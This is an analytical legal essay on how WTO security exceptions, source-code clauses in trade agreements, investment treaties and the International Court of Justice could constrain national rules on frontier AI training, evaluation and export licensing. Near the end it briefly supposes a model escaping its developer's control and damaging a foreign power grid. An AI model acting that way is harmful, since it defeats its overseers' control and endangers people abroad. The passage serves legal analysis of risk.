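The United States has tried to get WTO members to overrule the panels. In December 2024 it proposed an authoritative interpretation under which a panel could only note that a member had invoked the exception. In return, according to the Third World Network (TWN), a complainant that agreed not to challenge the invocation could bring a *non-violation* claim, a claim that a measure has deprived it of expected benefits even if the measure is lawful. The defending member would agree not to contest that claim, provided the complainant had not taken countermeasures of its own. An arbitrator would then determine the level of harm, and the complainant could suspend tariff concessions of equivalent value. *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) notes that the earlier American suggestion of an interpretation had raised the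 concern that non-violation claims are hard to win. A promise not to contest them would largely meet that concern.

USTR's December 2025 paper asked for a "shared understanding" that would prevent second-guessing of security decisions. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) returned to an authoritative interpretation just before the WTO's March ministerial conference in Cameroon. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) records that each member would determine both whether its action was necessary and whether one of the required circumstances was present.

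Under WTO rules, an authoritative interpretation needs the support of three-quarters of the members, or 125 of 166, and in practice members try to decide by consensus. They do not appear to have adopted one. In *WTO General Council Meeting*, US ambassador Barloon (2026) said in May that the United States was disappointed that members had not delivered key outcomes at the conference. The proposed interpretation would have protected the American chip licence from a ruling on its justification, but it would also have protected a Chinese model licence or any other restriction that a member chose to call a security measure.

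Trade agreements outside the main WTO texts vary in how they handle the security exception. ASEAN's *2nd Protocol to Amend ATIGA Appendix Chapter 14* (2025), which updates the goods agreement among South-East Asian countries, repeats GATT's wording on military supplies. The draft WTO agreement on electronic commerce of July 2024 applies the existing security exceptions in GATT and GATS. *Is the U.S. Going to Propose Security Exception Reforms?* (2024) reports that the United States said the draft fell short, partly because of this clause.

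The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada drops the three classes, as does the Pacific trade agreement known as the CPTPP. Under both, a party may apply any measure that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, so a panel could review little beyond whether the party acted in good faith. A footnote in the US agreement with South Korea goes further, requiring a panel to find that the exception applies once a party invokes it.

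The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, whose members include China, Japan and South Korea, extends GATT's list to cover action to protect critical public infrastructure and action taken in a national emergency as well as an international one. A government that restricted a model for fear of cyberattacks on its power grid would have a much better defence there than under GATT. But these broader clauses apply only to claims under the agreements that contain them. Japan could still take a complaint about a Chinese model licence to the WTO, where a panel would judge it under the narrower wording of 1947.

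## Source code clauses and digital trade agreements

Some trade agreements, unlike WTO law, forbid governments from demanding a foreign company's source code (the instructions programmers write) as a condition of selling software in their markets. Irion (2022) points out in *Algorithms Off-limits?* that the demand itself is the breach, even if the government discriminates against no one and keeps its market open. A government that challenged a release duty under one of these agreements would therefore have much less to prove than at the WTO. The dispute would be about which materials the clause covers and whether an exception applies.

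Negotiators wrote the source code clause to stop forced technology transfer, in which a government makes a foreign company hand over its technology before it can do business. The first binding versions date from 2018. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, to which China belongs, has no such clause.

### The main versions

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, the Pacific trade agreement, has the oldest wording. The article covers only mass-market software and products containing it, and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It allows a government to order a company to change its code to comply with the law, but gives regulators no right to see the code.

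Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) drops the mass-market limit. It also protects "an algorithm expressed in that source code", meaning a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. A regulator or court may still require the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided it guards against leaks. A 2019 digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan repeats this text.

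The EU's agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom do not mention algorithms, but their basic ban on demanding source code is wider than the one in the CPTPP and the USMCA. Those two agreements forbid demanding code "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of the software. The EU agreements omit those words, so a demand for code can be a breach even if the company may refuse and keep selling.

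Article 207 of the EU–UK agreement exempts demands for source code from courts, competition authorities, and regulators enforcing laws on "the protection of public safety with regard to users online". It also confirms that the general and security exceptions can apply to a certification procedure. Article 8.73 of the older EU–Japan agreement exempts competition cases and the enforcement of intellectual property, but a safety regulator would have to rely on the general exceptions and bear the burden of proof.

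Newer agreements vary in how much access to source code they give regulators. The UK-Ukraine agreement drops the word "specific" and adds "designated conformity assessment" bodies to those that may demand code, according to Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*. The EU-India agreement seems to give regulators less access. *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance*, published by Tech Policy Press, calls its exceptions narrow and largely reactive, and warns that they may leave Indian regulators unable to audit algorithms proactively.

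All these clauses protect only software owned by a person or company from another party to the agreement, which greatly reduces their importance for frontier AI. The EU has no free trade agreement with the United States or China, so neither government could use such a clause against the AI Act. Britain could do so for Google DeepMind, but only if the London company, rather than its American parent, owned the code. American developers have this protection in Canada, Mexico and Japan, although the agreement with Japan provides no panel to enforce it.

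### Are model weights source code?

None of the main agreements defines source code, so a panel would start from the term's ordinary meaning. Irion uses the *Oxford English Dictionary* definition, "a program in a source language", which a computer must convert into machine-readable form before running it. She argues that code written by a machine counts too, and that an algorithm is covered once someone has expressed it in code. Jones and colleagues report that computer scientists have no settled definition, and think a panel might reasonably read the term to include training data and datasets.

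Weights do not fit the dictionary definition of source code well. Nobody writes them in a programming language, and a separate program reads them as it runs. Suppose a simple spam filter gives a message 2 points for each exclamation mark and 3 for each word in capitals, and blocks anything above 10. The 2 and the 3 are part of the source code if the programmer types them into the program, but not if the program reads them from another file, although the filter works the same way in both cases. A frontier model likewise keeps its weights in a separate file, which may hold a trillion numbers.

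A complainant under the USMCA could argue that the distinction between code and weights is artificial, because together they form a defined sequence of steps and the weights largely determine the result. A clause against forced technology transfer would also achieve little if it protected code that a competitor could rewrite in months but not weights that are very expensive to train.

This is a good argument about the clause's purpose, but the text protects only algorithms expressed "in that source code", and the weights are not in the source code. The UK–Ukraine agreement is clearer, because a footnote excludes the expression of an algorithm in any other form. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs how it inspects general-purpose models, also lists "access to source code" and "access to model weights" separately. That is only weak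 evidence of what a treaty means, since drafters often list things that overlap. Even so, weights are probably outside the CPTPP and European clauses, and a claim under the USMCA would be arguable at best.

Irion, like Jones and colleagues, also worries about application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another. Irion argues that these interfaces are written in source code, so the clause shields them too. That is plausible if a government demands the interface's code or tells a company how to write it, but much less plausible if an evaluator only wants to send prompts and read the answers, because millions of customers already do that without seeing the code.

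### Routine evaluation and the word "specific"

Both papers interpret the USMCA's exception as allowing investigations one case at a time. Irion says it applies to enforcement after the event, and Jones and colleagues repeat the criticism that it leaves no room for oversight before a product reaches the market. If they are right, a regulator could not demand a developer's code until after an accident.

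The wording allows a more generous reading, because inspections and examinations are often routine and the article does not require the regulator to suspect a breach first. An examination of one named model before its release is specific in the ordinary sense. A law that makes every developer deposit its code with a ministry is a harder case, because the deposit is not required for any particular examination.

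Suppose a regulator evaluates six models a year, opens a file on each and asks for source code every time. A complainant would argue that this is a general demand presented as six specific ones, especially if each file contained the same standard request for the whole codebase. The regulator would have a much stronger defense if it asked for code in only two cases and recorded why its other tests had left a question open.

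The exception also covers only code supplied to "the regulatory body", though many governments expect private firms to do much of the testing. A regulator could probably hire such a firm to examine code on its behalf, but a law that made developers give academics or journalists access to their code would not qualify. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about trade unions and consumer groups, which may want to check a system before anyone uses it on their members.

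### One regulator, four requests

Canada belongs to both the CPTPP and the USMCA. Suppose it requires its regulator to evaluate a frontier model before anyone may sell it there. The regulator asks an American and a Japanese developer for the weights, the training code, the code that runs the finished model for customers, and API access for testing.

Both agreements bar Canada from demanding a program's source code as a condition for the sale or use of that program, or of products containing it. A developer sells its model but not the program that trained it, which stays in its home country. On a literal reading, Canada may therefore demand the training code, though a panel might dislike a reading that leaves a valuable secret exposed. The result would be different if Canada required a licence to train models, because an American developer that trained a model in Canada would be using its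 training code there. The USMCA would then protect the code. The CPTPP would not, because it protects only mass-market software, and a laboratory's own training program hardly qualifies as mass-market.

The code that runs the model is a more ordinary case because customers in Canada use that software. Against the American developer, Canada would need the exception for a specific examination. Against the Japanese developer, it would have to either argue that a hosted model is not mass-market software or rely on the CPTPP's general exceptions. The mass-market argument is difficult to make if the developer sells the same subscription to everyone.

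The table adds the EU–UK agreement, as it would apply if an EU regulator made the same requests of a British developer.

| Request under a release duty | CPTPP | USMCA | EU–UK agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Probably outside the clause | Arguably covered as an algorithm | Probably outside |
| Training code | Probably outside | Probably outside | Covered; needs an exception |
| Code that runs the model | Covered if mass-market; needs a general exception | Covered; allowed for a specific examination | Covered; needs an exception |
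| Test access through an API | Outside on the better reading | Outside on the better reading | Outside on the better reading |

A regulator could therefore obtain much of what it needs without relying on an exception. Jones and colleagues distinguish black-box testing, in which an auditor sees only inputs and outputs, from white-box testing, which gives access to the weights and internal calculations. They cite research finding that black-box tests alone are not rigorous enough. If the clause does not cover weights, most white-box testing also falls outside it, and the remaining dispute is about code.

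The EU now has powers close to those in this example. The AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission must issue a decision specifying the access it wants and the deadline. It may ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the ability to inspect and modify the model's state while it runs. It may also require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the inspectors did. Outside experts must follow security protocols and keep what they learn confidential. The rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

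A separate decision for each model, with confidentiality rules, would satisfy even the USMCA's exception, although the EU is not a party to that agreement. The exception in the EU–UK agreement fits less well because it concerns public safety "with regard to users online", and a model that helps someone make a pathogen mainly endangers people who never use it. The EU could reply that the danger comes from what users do online. If a panel rejected that reading, the EU would rely on the general exception for life and health, where the requirement to tailor access to the purpose of the evaluation would help it show that the measure is necessary.

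### How the clause changed the AI Act

The best evidence that a source code clause has affected an AI rule comes from internal European Commission documents, which Irion obtained through a freedom of information request. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* (Bertuzzi, 2023) reported on them for the news site Euractiv. The documents showed that the Commission's trade department had sent several requests about the draft AI Act to the department responsible for digital policy. According to Bertuzzi, they also showed that the Act restricted public authorities' and external auditors' access to source code on the basis of a digital trade agreement.

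The text of the Act is consistent with this account. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have given market surveillance authorities access to a high-risk system's source code, on a reasoned request, if they needed it to assess compliance. Article 74(13) of the final Act also requires them to have first exhausted tests and audits based on the developer's data and documents, or to have found them insufficient.

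The documents are good evidence that trade officials intervened and that they gave the EU's trade commitments as a reason. They are weaker evidence that the commitments alone caused the change, because China had also asked the EU to drop the requirement and companies have their own reasons to keep their code secret. Later accounts add little independent support. Domínguez de Olazábal (2025), in *Digital Trade Agreements*, a paper for the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), writes that legislators "were compelled to scale back their regulatory ambitions". Jones and colleagues also write that the EU had to reduce its ambitions, but both accounts cite the Euractiv report.

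The documents also do not establish that the original draft would have breached a trade agreement. Officials gave cautious advice within their own government, and no panel tested it. The EU could have argued that its certification procedure was necessary to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

The trade department may have worried more about weakening its position in negotiations than about losing a case. The EU was then asking other countries to accept source code clauses, and a broad power of access in its own law would have given them an easy argument for refusing. Irion's own request, *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs* (2022), sought any legal assessment of whether the clause was compatible with EU law, and was only partially successful. In a separate request in April 2023, a non-governmental organisation asked for everything the department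 had sent or received on the draft AI Act. The Commission identified 14 documents and withheld two completely and two in part. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* records the Commission's explanation that disclosure could help the EU's negotiating partners, both at the WTO and in bilateral talks on digital trade. The Commission released more in September 2024, after the Act had passed and some of the talks had ended.

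This looks like regulatory chill, and it is unusually well documented. The Commission's own trade officials raised the objection while the law was still a draft, so no foreign government had to sue. But the effect was modest. Authorities kept a right to access the source code of high-risk systems, and the Commission gained a separate and broader power over general-purpose models. The evidence shows that a source code clause can help narrow an AI rule, but not that one weakened the EU's power to inspect frontier models.

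### Is the clause worth having?

Defenders of source code clauses start from a real problem. Irion quotes research from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development describing governments that use registration or certification to obtain secrets they do not seem to need. A company that must reveal its code to sell in a country may find that a local competitor soon has it. Most versions of the clause let courts or regulators see code in some circumstances, so defenders can say that it blocks only speculative demands for code. For frontier AI, they could add that every ministry holding a copy of a developer's code is another place from which someone could steal it.

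Some companies object to disclosure whether or not a trade agreement restricts it. In a June 2025 paper on simplifying the AI Act, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) proposed removing the Act's provisions on access to source code. Removing them would end the conflict with the EU's trade agreements, but regulators would lose a tool they may need.

Critics reply that the clause is meant to stop governments from forcing companies to hand over technology, but most of those accused of doing so have not signed it, as Jones and colleagues note. The EU, Britain, Japan and the United States have signed it, but no one accuses them of the practice. Copyright and trade secret law already protect code, and companies can enforce those rights themselves, whereas only governments can invoke the trade clause. Irion adds that the exceptions allow only public bodies to access code, although outsiders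 often find problems that regulators miss. For example, American academics examined code to find the part that let Volkswagen cheat in diesel emissions tests.

Critics fear that the general exceptions will not protect a reasonable rule. Domínguez de Olazábal cites a count by Public Citizen, an American consumer group that campaigns on trade policy, in which only 2 of 48 attempts to use such exceptions under GATT and GATS succeeded. The figure is discouraging, but it leaves out most of the easy cases because governments rarely litigate over rules that are plainly justified. Some defences also failed because of a discriminatory exemption that the government could have removed, as with Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres. A regulator that asked every developer for the same code under the same safeguards would have better odds than 2 in 48.

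The critics are more convincing about the drafting. EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings* objects that the EU–Singapore agreement subjects the exceptions to its source code article to proportionality tests. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that companies would use the requirement that access be "proportionate and targeted" to delay investigations. A developer could benefit from the delay even if its objection to access failed.

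Jones and colleagues would prefer to remove the clause and strengthen trade secret protection instead. Failing that, they would define source code narrowly, exclude APIs and exempt any assessment done by or on behalf of a regulator. For frontier AI, this narrower clause seems sufficient if the definition also excludes weights. It would let evaluators do their work and still prevent a government from demanding code to give to a domestic competitor.

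### Governments change course

The United States withdrew its support for source code clauses in October 2023, along with rules on data flows, server location and non-discrimination. Jones and colleagues report that it wanted more freedom to regulate AI and other digital technologies. New Zealand has also stopped negotiating source code clauses. Its Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, had found that the CPTPP's version did not adequately address concerns about biased algorithms and training data. The EU, Britain, Japan, Australia and Singapore have continued to negotiate the clauses, usually with wider exceptions.

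The American change had its clearest effect at the WTO. In 2022, 86 members were negotiating an agreement on electronic commerce. The United States, the EU, Japan and others supported a source code clause, while China opposed one. The text that negotiators settled in July 2024 has no such clause, so even if the agreement takes effect, it will give nobody a new argument against a regulator that inspects a model's code. Adding the agreement to the WTO's rules would require a consensus of all members, including those that took no part in the negotiations.

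That text would also ban customs duties on electronic transmissions among its parties, which matters more now that the WTO-wide ban has lapsed. WTO members first agreed to that ban in 1998 and kept renewing it until March 2026. The lapse removed a general WTO obstacle to taxing downloads at the border, but separate bans in trade agreements such as the CPTPP and the USMCA still bind the parties to those agreements.

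The lapse does not directly affect any of the four test measures, because a government can license or evaluate a model without charging a duty on it. It may matter to a country that wants to make foreign models more expensive. A 10 per cent duty on a $20 monthly subscription would add $2, which the government would have to collect from payment records. If access to a hosted model is a service, a charge on foreign suppliers alone might also breach the national treatment commitments that many members have made for computer services. The end of the ban therefore gives governments less freedom to charge duties on hosted models than on downloads.

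The American reversal did not cancel agreements already in force. Article 19.16 of the USMCA still binds the United States, and it still protects American developers in Canada and Mexico. The USMCA required its parties to hold a joint review in July 2026 and to say whether they wanted to extend the agreement for another 16 years. If any party declines, the agreement continues until 2036 with a review every year. The review does not itself change the digital chapter. Removing the source code clause, or adding a clear exception for evaluation before release, would require an amendment that all three countries accept, unless one of them withdraws first.

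## Courts and tribunals outside trade law

Most claims under WTO law and digital trade agreements challenge a rule as too strict. Companies can bring similar complaints to investment tribunals and, through national courts, to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A state could instead ask the International Court of Justice to find another country's AI rules too weak.

### What an investment treaty protects

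More than 2,000 investment treaties are in force, most of them between two countries. A state usually consents to arbitration in the treaty itself, so a company from one country that has invested in the other can file a claim without further consent from the state.

The most familiar protection is against expropriation without compensation. A state expropriates directly when it seizes a factory, and indirectly when it leaves the owner the title but takes away use or control. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Turning up the heat on tech investors* (2024) notes that treaties generally require the state to pay fair market value. Britain paid the Chinese company CGN £100 million when it excluded the company from the Sizewell nuclear project, and the payment may have kept the exclusion lawful.

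The promise of *fair and equitable treatment* is vaguer. It protects an investor against arbitrary or bad-faith treatment, and sometimes against a state that breaks assurances the investor relied on. Many treaties also give investors national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment.

If these promises had no limit, states would have to pay for banning almost any dangerous product. Tribunals therefore recognise *police powers*, under which a state owes no compensation for a proportionate, non-discriminatory rule that it adopts in good faith to protect the public.

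*Philip Morris v. Uruguay*, decided in 2016, is the leading case on public health. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80 per cent of each cigarette packet. It had also limited each brand to a single variety, because smokers might think a "light" or "gold" version was safer. Philip Morris stopped selling 7 of its 13 varieties in Uruguay and claimed about $22 million under a treaty between Uruguay and Switzerland.

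The tribunal found no expropriation, because the business had kept enough of its value and because both rules were a valid use of police powers. On fair treatment, it held that a maker of harmful products cannot expect the rules never to get stricter unless the state has specifically promised this. It also let Uruguay rely on international research instead of doing its own. One of the three arbitrators dissented on the single-variety rule, which he considered arbitrary, partly because Uruguay had hardly studied it before adopting it. Philip Morris had to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs.

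A government could defend a training licence in the same way, but with weaker evidence. Uruguay could cite decades of research on smoking and a World Health Organization treaty, and it still failed to persuade one of the arbitrators. A ministry that licenses AI training should therefore record which experts it consulted and which alternatives it considered.

The tribunal in *Philip Morris v. Australia* did not reach any of these questions. Australia announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes, a law that WTO panels later upheld. In February 2011 a Philip Morris company in Hong Kong acquired the Australian business and then sued under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse of process, because the group had restructured mainly to get treaty protection for a dispute it could already foresee. An AI developer that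 moves its holding company to Singapore may therefore be able to use Singapore's treaties to challenge a training licence if it moves before anyone proposes the licence, but probably not if it moves after the bill is published.

States sometimes compensate investors for losses caused by safety rules. Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear plants early, only months after extending their operating lives, and the Swedish energy company Vattenfall claimed €4.7 billion. UNCTAD's *Sweden*, a list of cases kept by the UN's trade and development body, records a settlement of €1.425 billion in 2021. The settlement is weak evidence of how the tribunal would have ruled, since the German Constitutional Court had also found that the operators were entitled to some compensation. But Germany had encouraged the investment shortly before reducing its value, and governments that compete for AI data centres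 risk doing the same.

In a hypothetical case, a South Korean company builds a $4 billion data centre abroad to rent to laboratories for training. The host country then introduces a training licence and refuses to permit the largest runs. The company instead rents the machines to businesses that run finished models, and the data centre is now worth $2.5 billion. An expropriation claim would probably fail because the company still controls a profitable asset worth more than 60 per cent of its cost. A claim about fair treatment would depend on what officials had promised. If a minister had guaranteed in writing that the centre could host frontier training for ten years, the company might recover much of the $1.5 billion loss. Without such a guarantee, it would probably recover nothing. The tribunal would not order the country to issue the permit in either case.

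### Investors against security measures

*Huawei v. Sweden* is the pending case closest to a dispute over frontier AI, because it concerns a security rule on an advanced technology. In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator let four operators bid in an auction of 5G frequencies on condition that they installed no new equipment from Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese supplier, in the central functions of networks using those frequencies. They also had to remove the two companies' existing equipment from those functions by 1 January 2025.

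Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) alleges unfair treatment, discrimination and expropriation. It says that Sweden's 5G ban will last 25 years, that the regulator relied on vague and unsubstantiated security concerns, and that Huawei's main global competitor, Ericsson, is Swedish. Huawei had also challenged the ban in Swedish courts, but an appeals court upheld it, according to TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network*. That judgment does not decide the arbitration, in which the tribunal applies the 1982 treaty between Sweden and China.

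UNCTAD lists Huawei's claim at 5.2 billion Swedish kronor, about $569 million. The case is before a tribunal at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden's Request To Bifurcate Huawei's 5G Ban Claim* (2023) reports that in 2023 the tribunal refused to hear Sweden's objections separately because it found them intertwined with the merits. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) records a hearing from 25 November to 5 December 2024. The tribunal does not appear to have published an award since then.

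Huawei's strongest claim is probably discrimination, because the regulator named two companies instead of setting a standard for all suppliers. Sweden can answer that a supplier subject to Chinese law poses a different risk from Ericsson. A release duty that applied to every developer above a capability threshold would avoid this dispute, but a rule barring models from one country would raise it again.

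A tribunal can accept a security defence for one part of a measure and reject it for the rest. In 2011 India cancelled a contract for satellite spectrum, partly because its armed forces wanted the frequencies. The tribunal in *CC/Devas v. India* (2016) accepted the security defence for the 60 per cent of the spectrum reserved for military use, but found that India had expropriated the other 40 per cent. A second tribunal, hearing a claim by Deutsche Telekom under a different treaty, rejected the defence altogether. If a government feared only military models but banned a foreign company's data centre from training any model, a tribunal could similarly accept the defence for only part of the ban.

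Many older treaties have no security exception. *A Crash Foretold*, a Wolters Kluwer analysis of Nexperia, points out that the treaty between China and the Netherlands is one of them. Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order under a 1952 law on emergency supplies, giving itself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's corporate decisions. It suspended the order in November. Wingtech says it will seek more than $8 billion in arbitration, according to NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover*.

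Wolters Kluwer's analysis finds an expropriation claim doubtful, because the government had not yet blocked any particular decision. A fair-treatment claim has a lower threshold, but Wingtech would have to show more than that the government stretched its reading of the 1952 law. If Wingtech proved a breach, the Netherlands would have to plead *necessity* under general international law, which requires a grave and imminent peril and no other way to avert it. That test is far harder to meet than GATT's security exception. A government that pleaded necessity to defend a licence requirement for AI training would have to explain why a danger that might take years to appear was already imminent.

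Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports that Dutch lawyer Onno Hennis thinks Wingtech is unlikely to recover the full sum. A Dutch court imposed its own measures on Nexperia almost immediately after the government acted, so it is hard to tell whose measures caused the losses. AI companies could face the same difficulty if a regulator suspended a model the same week a competitor released a better one.

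A national court may sometimes give quicker relief than a tribunal. In June 2026 a Danish court ordered the state to pay the telecoms company TDC NET about $12 million for making it remove Huawei equipment (Xu 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear removal*). TDC NET is Danish, so it could not have brought a treaty claim against Denmark as a foreign investor.

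### Which AI and chip companies have a treaty

The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other, which rules out the claims that would matter most. Without one, an American developer cannot bring a treaty claim against a Chinese release duty, nor can a Chinese cloud company against American rules. Treaty coverage varies between other pairs of countries.

| Investor from | State that makes the rule | Treaty arbitration |
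|---|---|---|
| United States | China | None |
| China | United States | None |
| China | Sweden, the Netherlands, Germany | Available |
| United States | United Kingdom, Germany, Japan | None |
| United States | Singapore, South Korea, Poland | Available |
| South Korea | China | Available |
| South Korea | United States | Available, but the claim fails if the United States invokes security |

Tribunals can hear investors' claims against China in practice as well as in principle. In an award published in January 2026, a tribunal accepted jurisdiction over a German investor's €90 million claim against China but rejected the claim, according to Law360's *Tribunal Finds Jurisdiction, Rejects German Investor's 90M Euro Claim Against China* (2026).

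A company covered by a suitable treaty also needs an investment in the regulating country. Tribunals often look for a contribution of resources, some risk, some duration and a benefit to the host economy. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law's *Technology based disputes and investment treaty arbitration* says that data centres and long-term contracts may qualify, but that businesses with few local assets have a harder case. An American laboratory that served Korean customers from computers in Virginia and had no Korean subsidiary would struggle to challenge a Korean release duty. Building a data centre near Seoul would greatly improve its position.

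Export licences mostly escape investment claims for a different reason. An American chipmaker cannot sue its own government as a foreign investor, and its foreign customer has usually invested at home rather than in the United States. In *Bayview v. Mexico* (2007), Texan farmers complained that Mexico had kept river water they were entitled to. The tribunal dismissed the case because their farms and investments were in Texas. A Brazilian hospital that cannot buy American chips is in much the same position. A Korean company with a laboratory in Texas might have a claim if the model access licence cut off its laboratory, but the security footnote in the US–Korea agreement would block the claim.

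In June 2026 the Swedish Supreme Court held that a most-favoured-nation clause may let an investor rely on a state's consent to arbitration in another treaty. The investor in the case, a British-Georgian national, could not use the forum named in the treaty between Britain and Georgia, so he relied on an offer of arbitration in Stockholm in Georgia's treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg. Mondaq's *Swedish Supreme Court* explains that a court must still find the state's unequivocal consent in each case. The ruling helps only investors who are already covered by a treaty. It could help Chinese companies in particular, because several of China's older treaties allow arbitration only about the amount of compensation for an expropriation.

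Commentators disagree about how soon investors will bring AI claims against states. Daily Jus' *Artificial intelligence disputes in investment treaty arbitrations* (2026) calls such claims a very likely, "if not an already existing, scenario". But Kluwer Arbitration Blog notes that technology companies have traditionally sued states less often than other investors have, and many of them depend on the goodwill of the governments they might sue. Some investors do challenge measures that states describe as security measures. *Russian oligarchs sue over sanctions*, a study by the campaign group PowerShift, counts $62 billion sought, rather than awarded, in claims and threatened claims by sanctioned people and companies.

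Some investment claims over AI could push governments towards stricter rules. *Generative AI and Copyright in the EU and the US* (2025) observes that many treaties count intellectual property as an investment. A foreign publisher might argue that a state failed to protect its books by letting developers train models on them without permission. The paper concludes that such claims could succeed in some scenarios. The publisher would be seeking compensation for past copying, but a government that lost might tighten its rules to avoid further claims.

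Investors who win also have a fairly good chance of turning an award into a court judgment. In March 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that Spain and Zimbabwe could not use state immunity to stop investors from registering ICSID awards in England. Mondaq's *State Immunity And ICSID Awards* adds that immunity still protects a state's assets when the investor tries to collect.

### Consent at the International Court of Justice

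The United States and China once accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, meaning they agreed in advance that other states could sue them over most disputes. The United States withdrew its acceptance in 1985, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for armed rebels. In 1972 the People's Republic of China rejected the previous Chinese government's 1946 acceptance.

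Some commercial treaties offer one narrow way to challenge export controls before the Court. After the Second World War, the United States signed treaties of friendship and commerce with several allies, including Japan and Germany, and either side may take a dispute about them to the Court. These treaties usually forbid each party to restrict exports to the other unless it equally restricts exports to all third countries. If the United States required a licence for chips going to Japan but not for chips going to Britain, Japan could in theory sue.

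The security exception in these treaties also protects the defending state less than GATT's does. In the Nicaragua case, the Court contrasted GATT's words "it considers necessary" with a treaty that exempted only measures "necessary" for essential security, and concluded that it could review necessity itself. However, Japan depends on the United States for its defence and would be very reluctant to bring such a case against it.

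### A duty to prevent harm abroad

Export licences are a poor subject for the Court, but a country that fears other countries' training runs could ask it whether those countries are doing enough to prevent harm abroad. International law requires a state to take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to other states. In 1949 the Court held that no state may knowingly let its territory be used for acts against the rights of other states. If this duty covers dangerous training, a state that lets laboratories train whatever they like may be breaking the law and would have to adopt stricter rules.

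In 1973, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The Court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory while the case was pending. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and went on testing in the atmosphere. In 1974, French leaders said publicly that they would hold no more atmospheric tests after that year's series. The Court held that these statements legally bound France and that there was nothing left to decide, so it never ruled on whether the tests were lawful.

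The *Nuclear Tests* cases show that a government can bind itself by making a clear public promise to other states. If a president announced, intending to be bound, that no laboratory in the country would train a model above a certain threshold, the announcement might create a legal duty. Most political speeches do not meet this standard. A state that has accepted the Court's general jurisdiction can also keep out later cases by withdrawing its acceptance, as France did in January 1974.

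The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, filed cases at the International Court of Justice in 2014 against nine nuclear powers for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so the cases against the United States, China and four others went no further. In 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three, finding that no legal dispute existed because the Marshall Islands had not made its complaint clear enough to those governments before filing. The vote in the British case was 8 to 8, and the president's casting vote decided it. Britain has since excluded most claims about nuclear weapons from the jurisdiction it accepts.

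A government planning a case about AI could avoid that mistake by sending a formal protest first. Ireland, for instance, could protest to Britain about training by a laboratory in London, then sue if Britain rejected the protest. Both countries accept the Court's jurisdiction, with reservations. Ireland could not bring such a case against the United States, where most frontier training takes place.

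The Court's advisory opinion of July 2025 on climate change gives Ireland's argument more substance. The judges unanimously held that general international law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, even if they have joined no climate treaty. They also held that a state may break this duty by failing to regulate private companies, for example when it licenses fossil fuel exploration. A state therefore cannot defend itself by saying that a private laboratory, and not the government, is training the model.

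It is less clear that the duty covers the harms people fear from AI. The climate opinion concerned the environment, so it most obviously covers the pollution from generating electricity for a training run. A complainant would need to extend the duty to epidemics or cyberattacks. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on hazardous activities that would both help and hurt this argument. The articles apply even when the probability of disastrous harm is low, but they cover only harm from an activity's *physical consequences*.

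A leak from a chemical plant clearly has physical consequences. A model that explains to a terrorist how to make a pathogen causes harm only through someone else's crime, perhaps years after training and in a third country. A model that escaped its developer's control and damaged a foreign power grid would be closer to the chemical leak, because no human choice would come between the activity and the harm. The duty therefore best fits cases where a model escapes control, which is the danger with the least evidence.

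Evidence would also be a problem under the general duty of due diligence. On climate, the Court could rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which almost all governments accept as the best available science. But experts on frontier AI disagree about whether the gravest dangers exist. A complainant's strongest argument would be that this uncertainty requires a state to investigate, since the climate opinion treats risk assessment and precaution as parts of due diligence.

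If the Court accepted all this, it would probably require a state to have a serious system for assessing and controlling dangerous training, without prescribing a computation limit. The 2001 articles call for prior authorisation of hazardous activities, which is very close to a training licence. A state that assessed each large run, set conditions and checked compliance would have a good defence even if something later went wrong. The duty would put much more pressure on a state with no rules.

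### Asking the Court about AI

An advisory opinion would not require the consent of the states concerned. The International Court of Justice (2024) explains that the UN General Assembly and Security Council may ask for one on any legal question. The United States and China have no veto in the Assembly. Some specialised UN agencies may also ask, but only about their own work. In 1996 the Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons because the question fell outside the organisation's functions.

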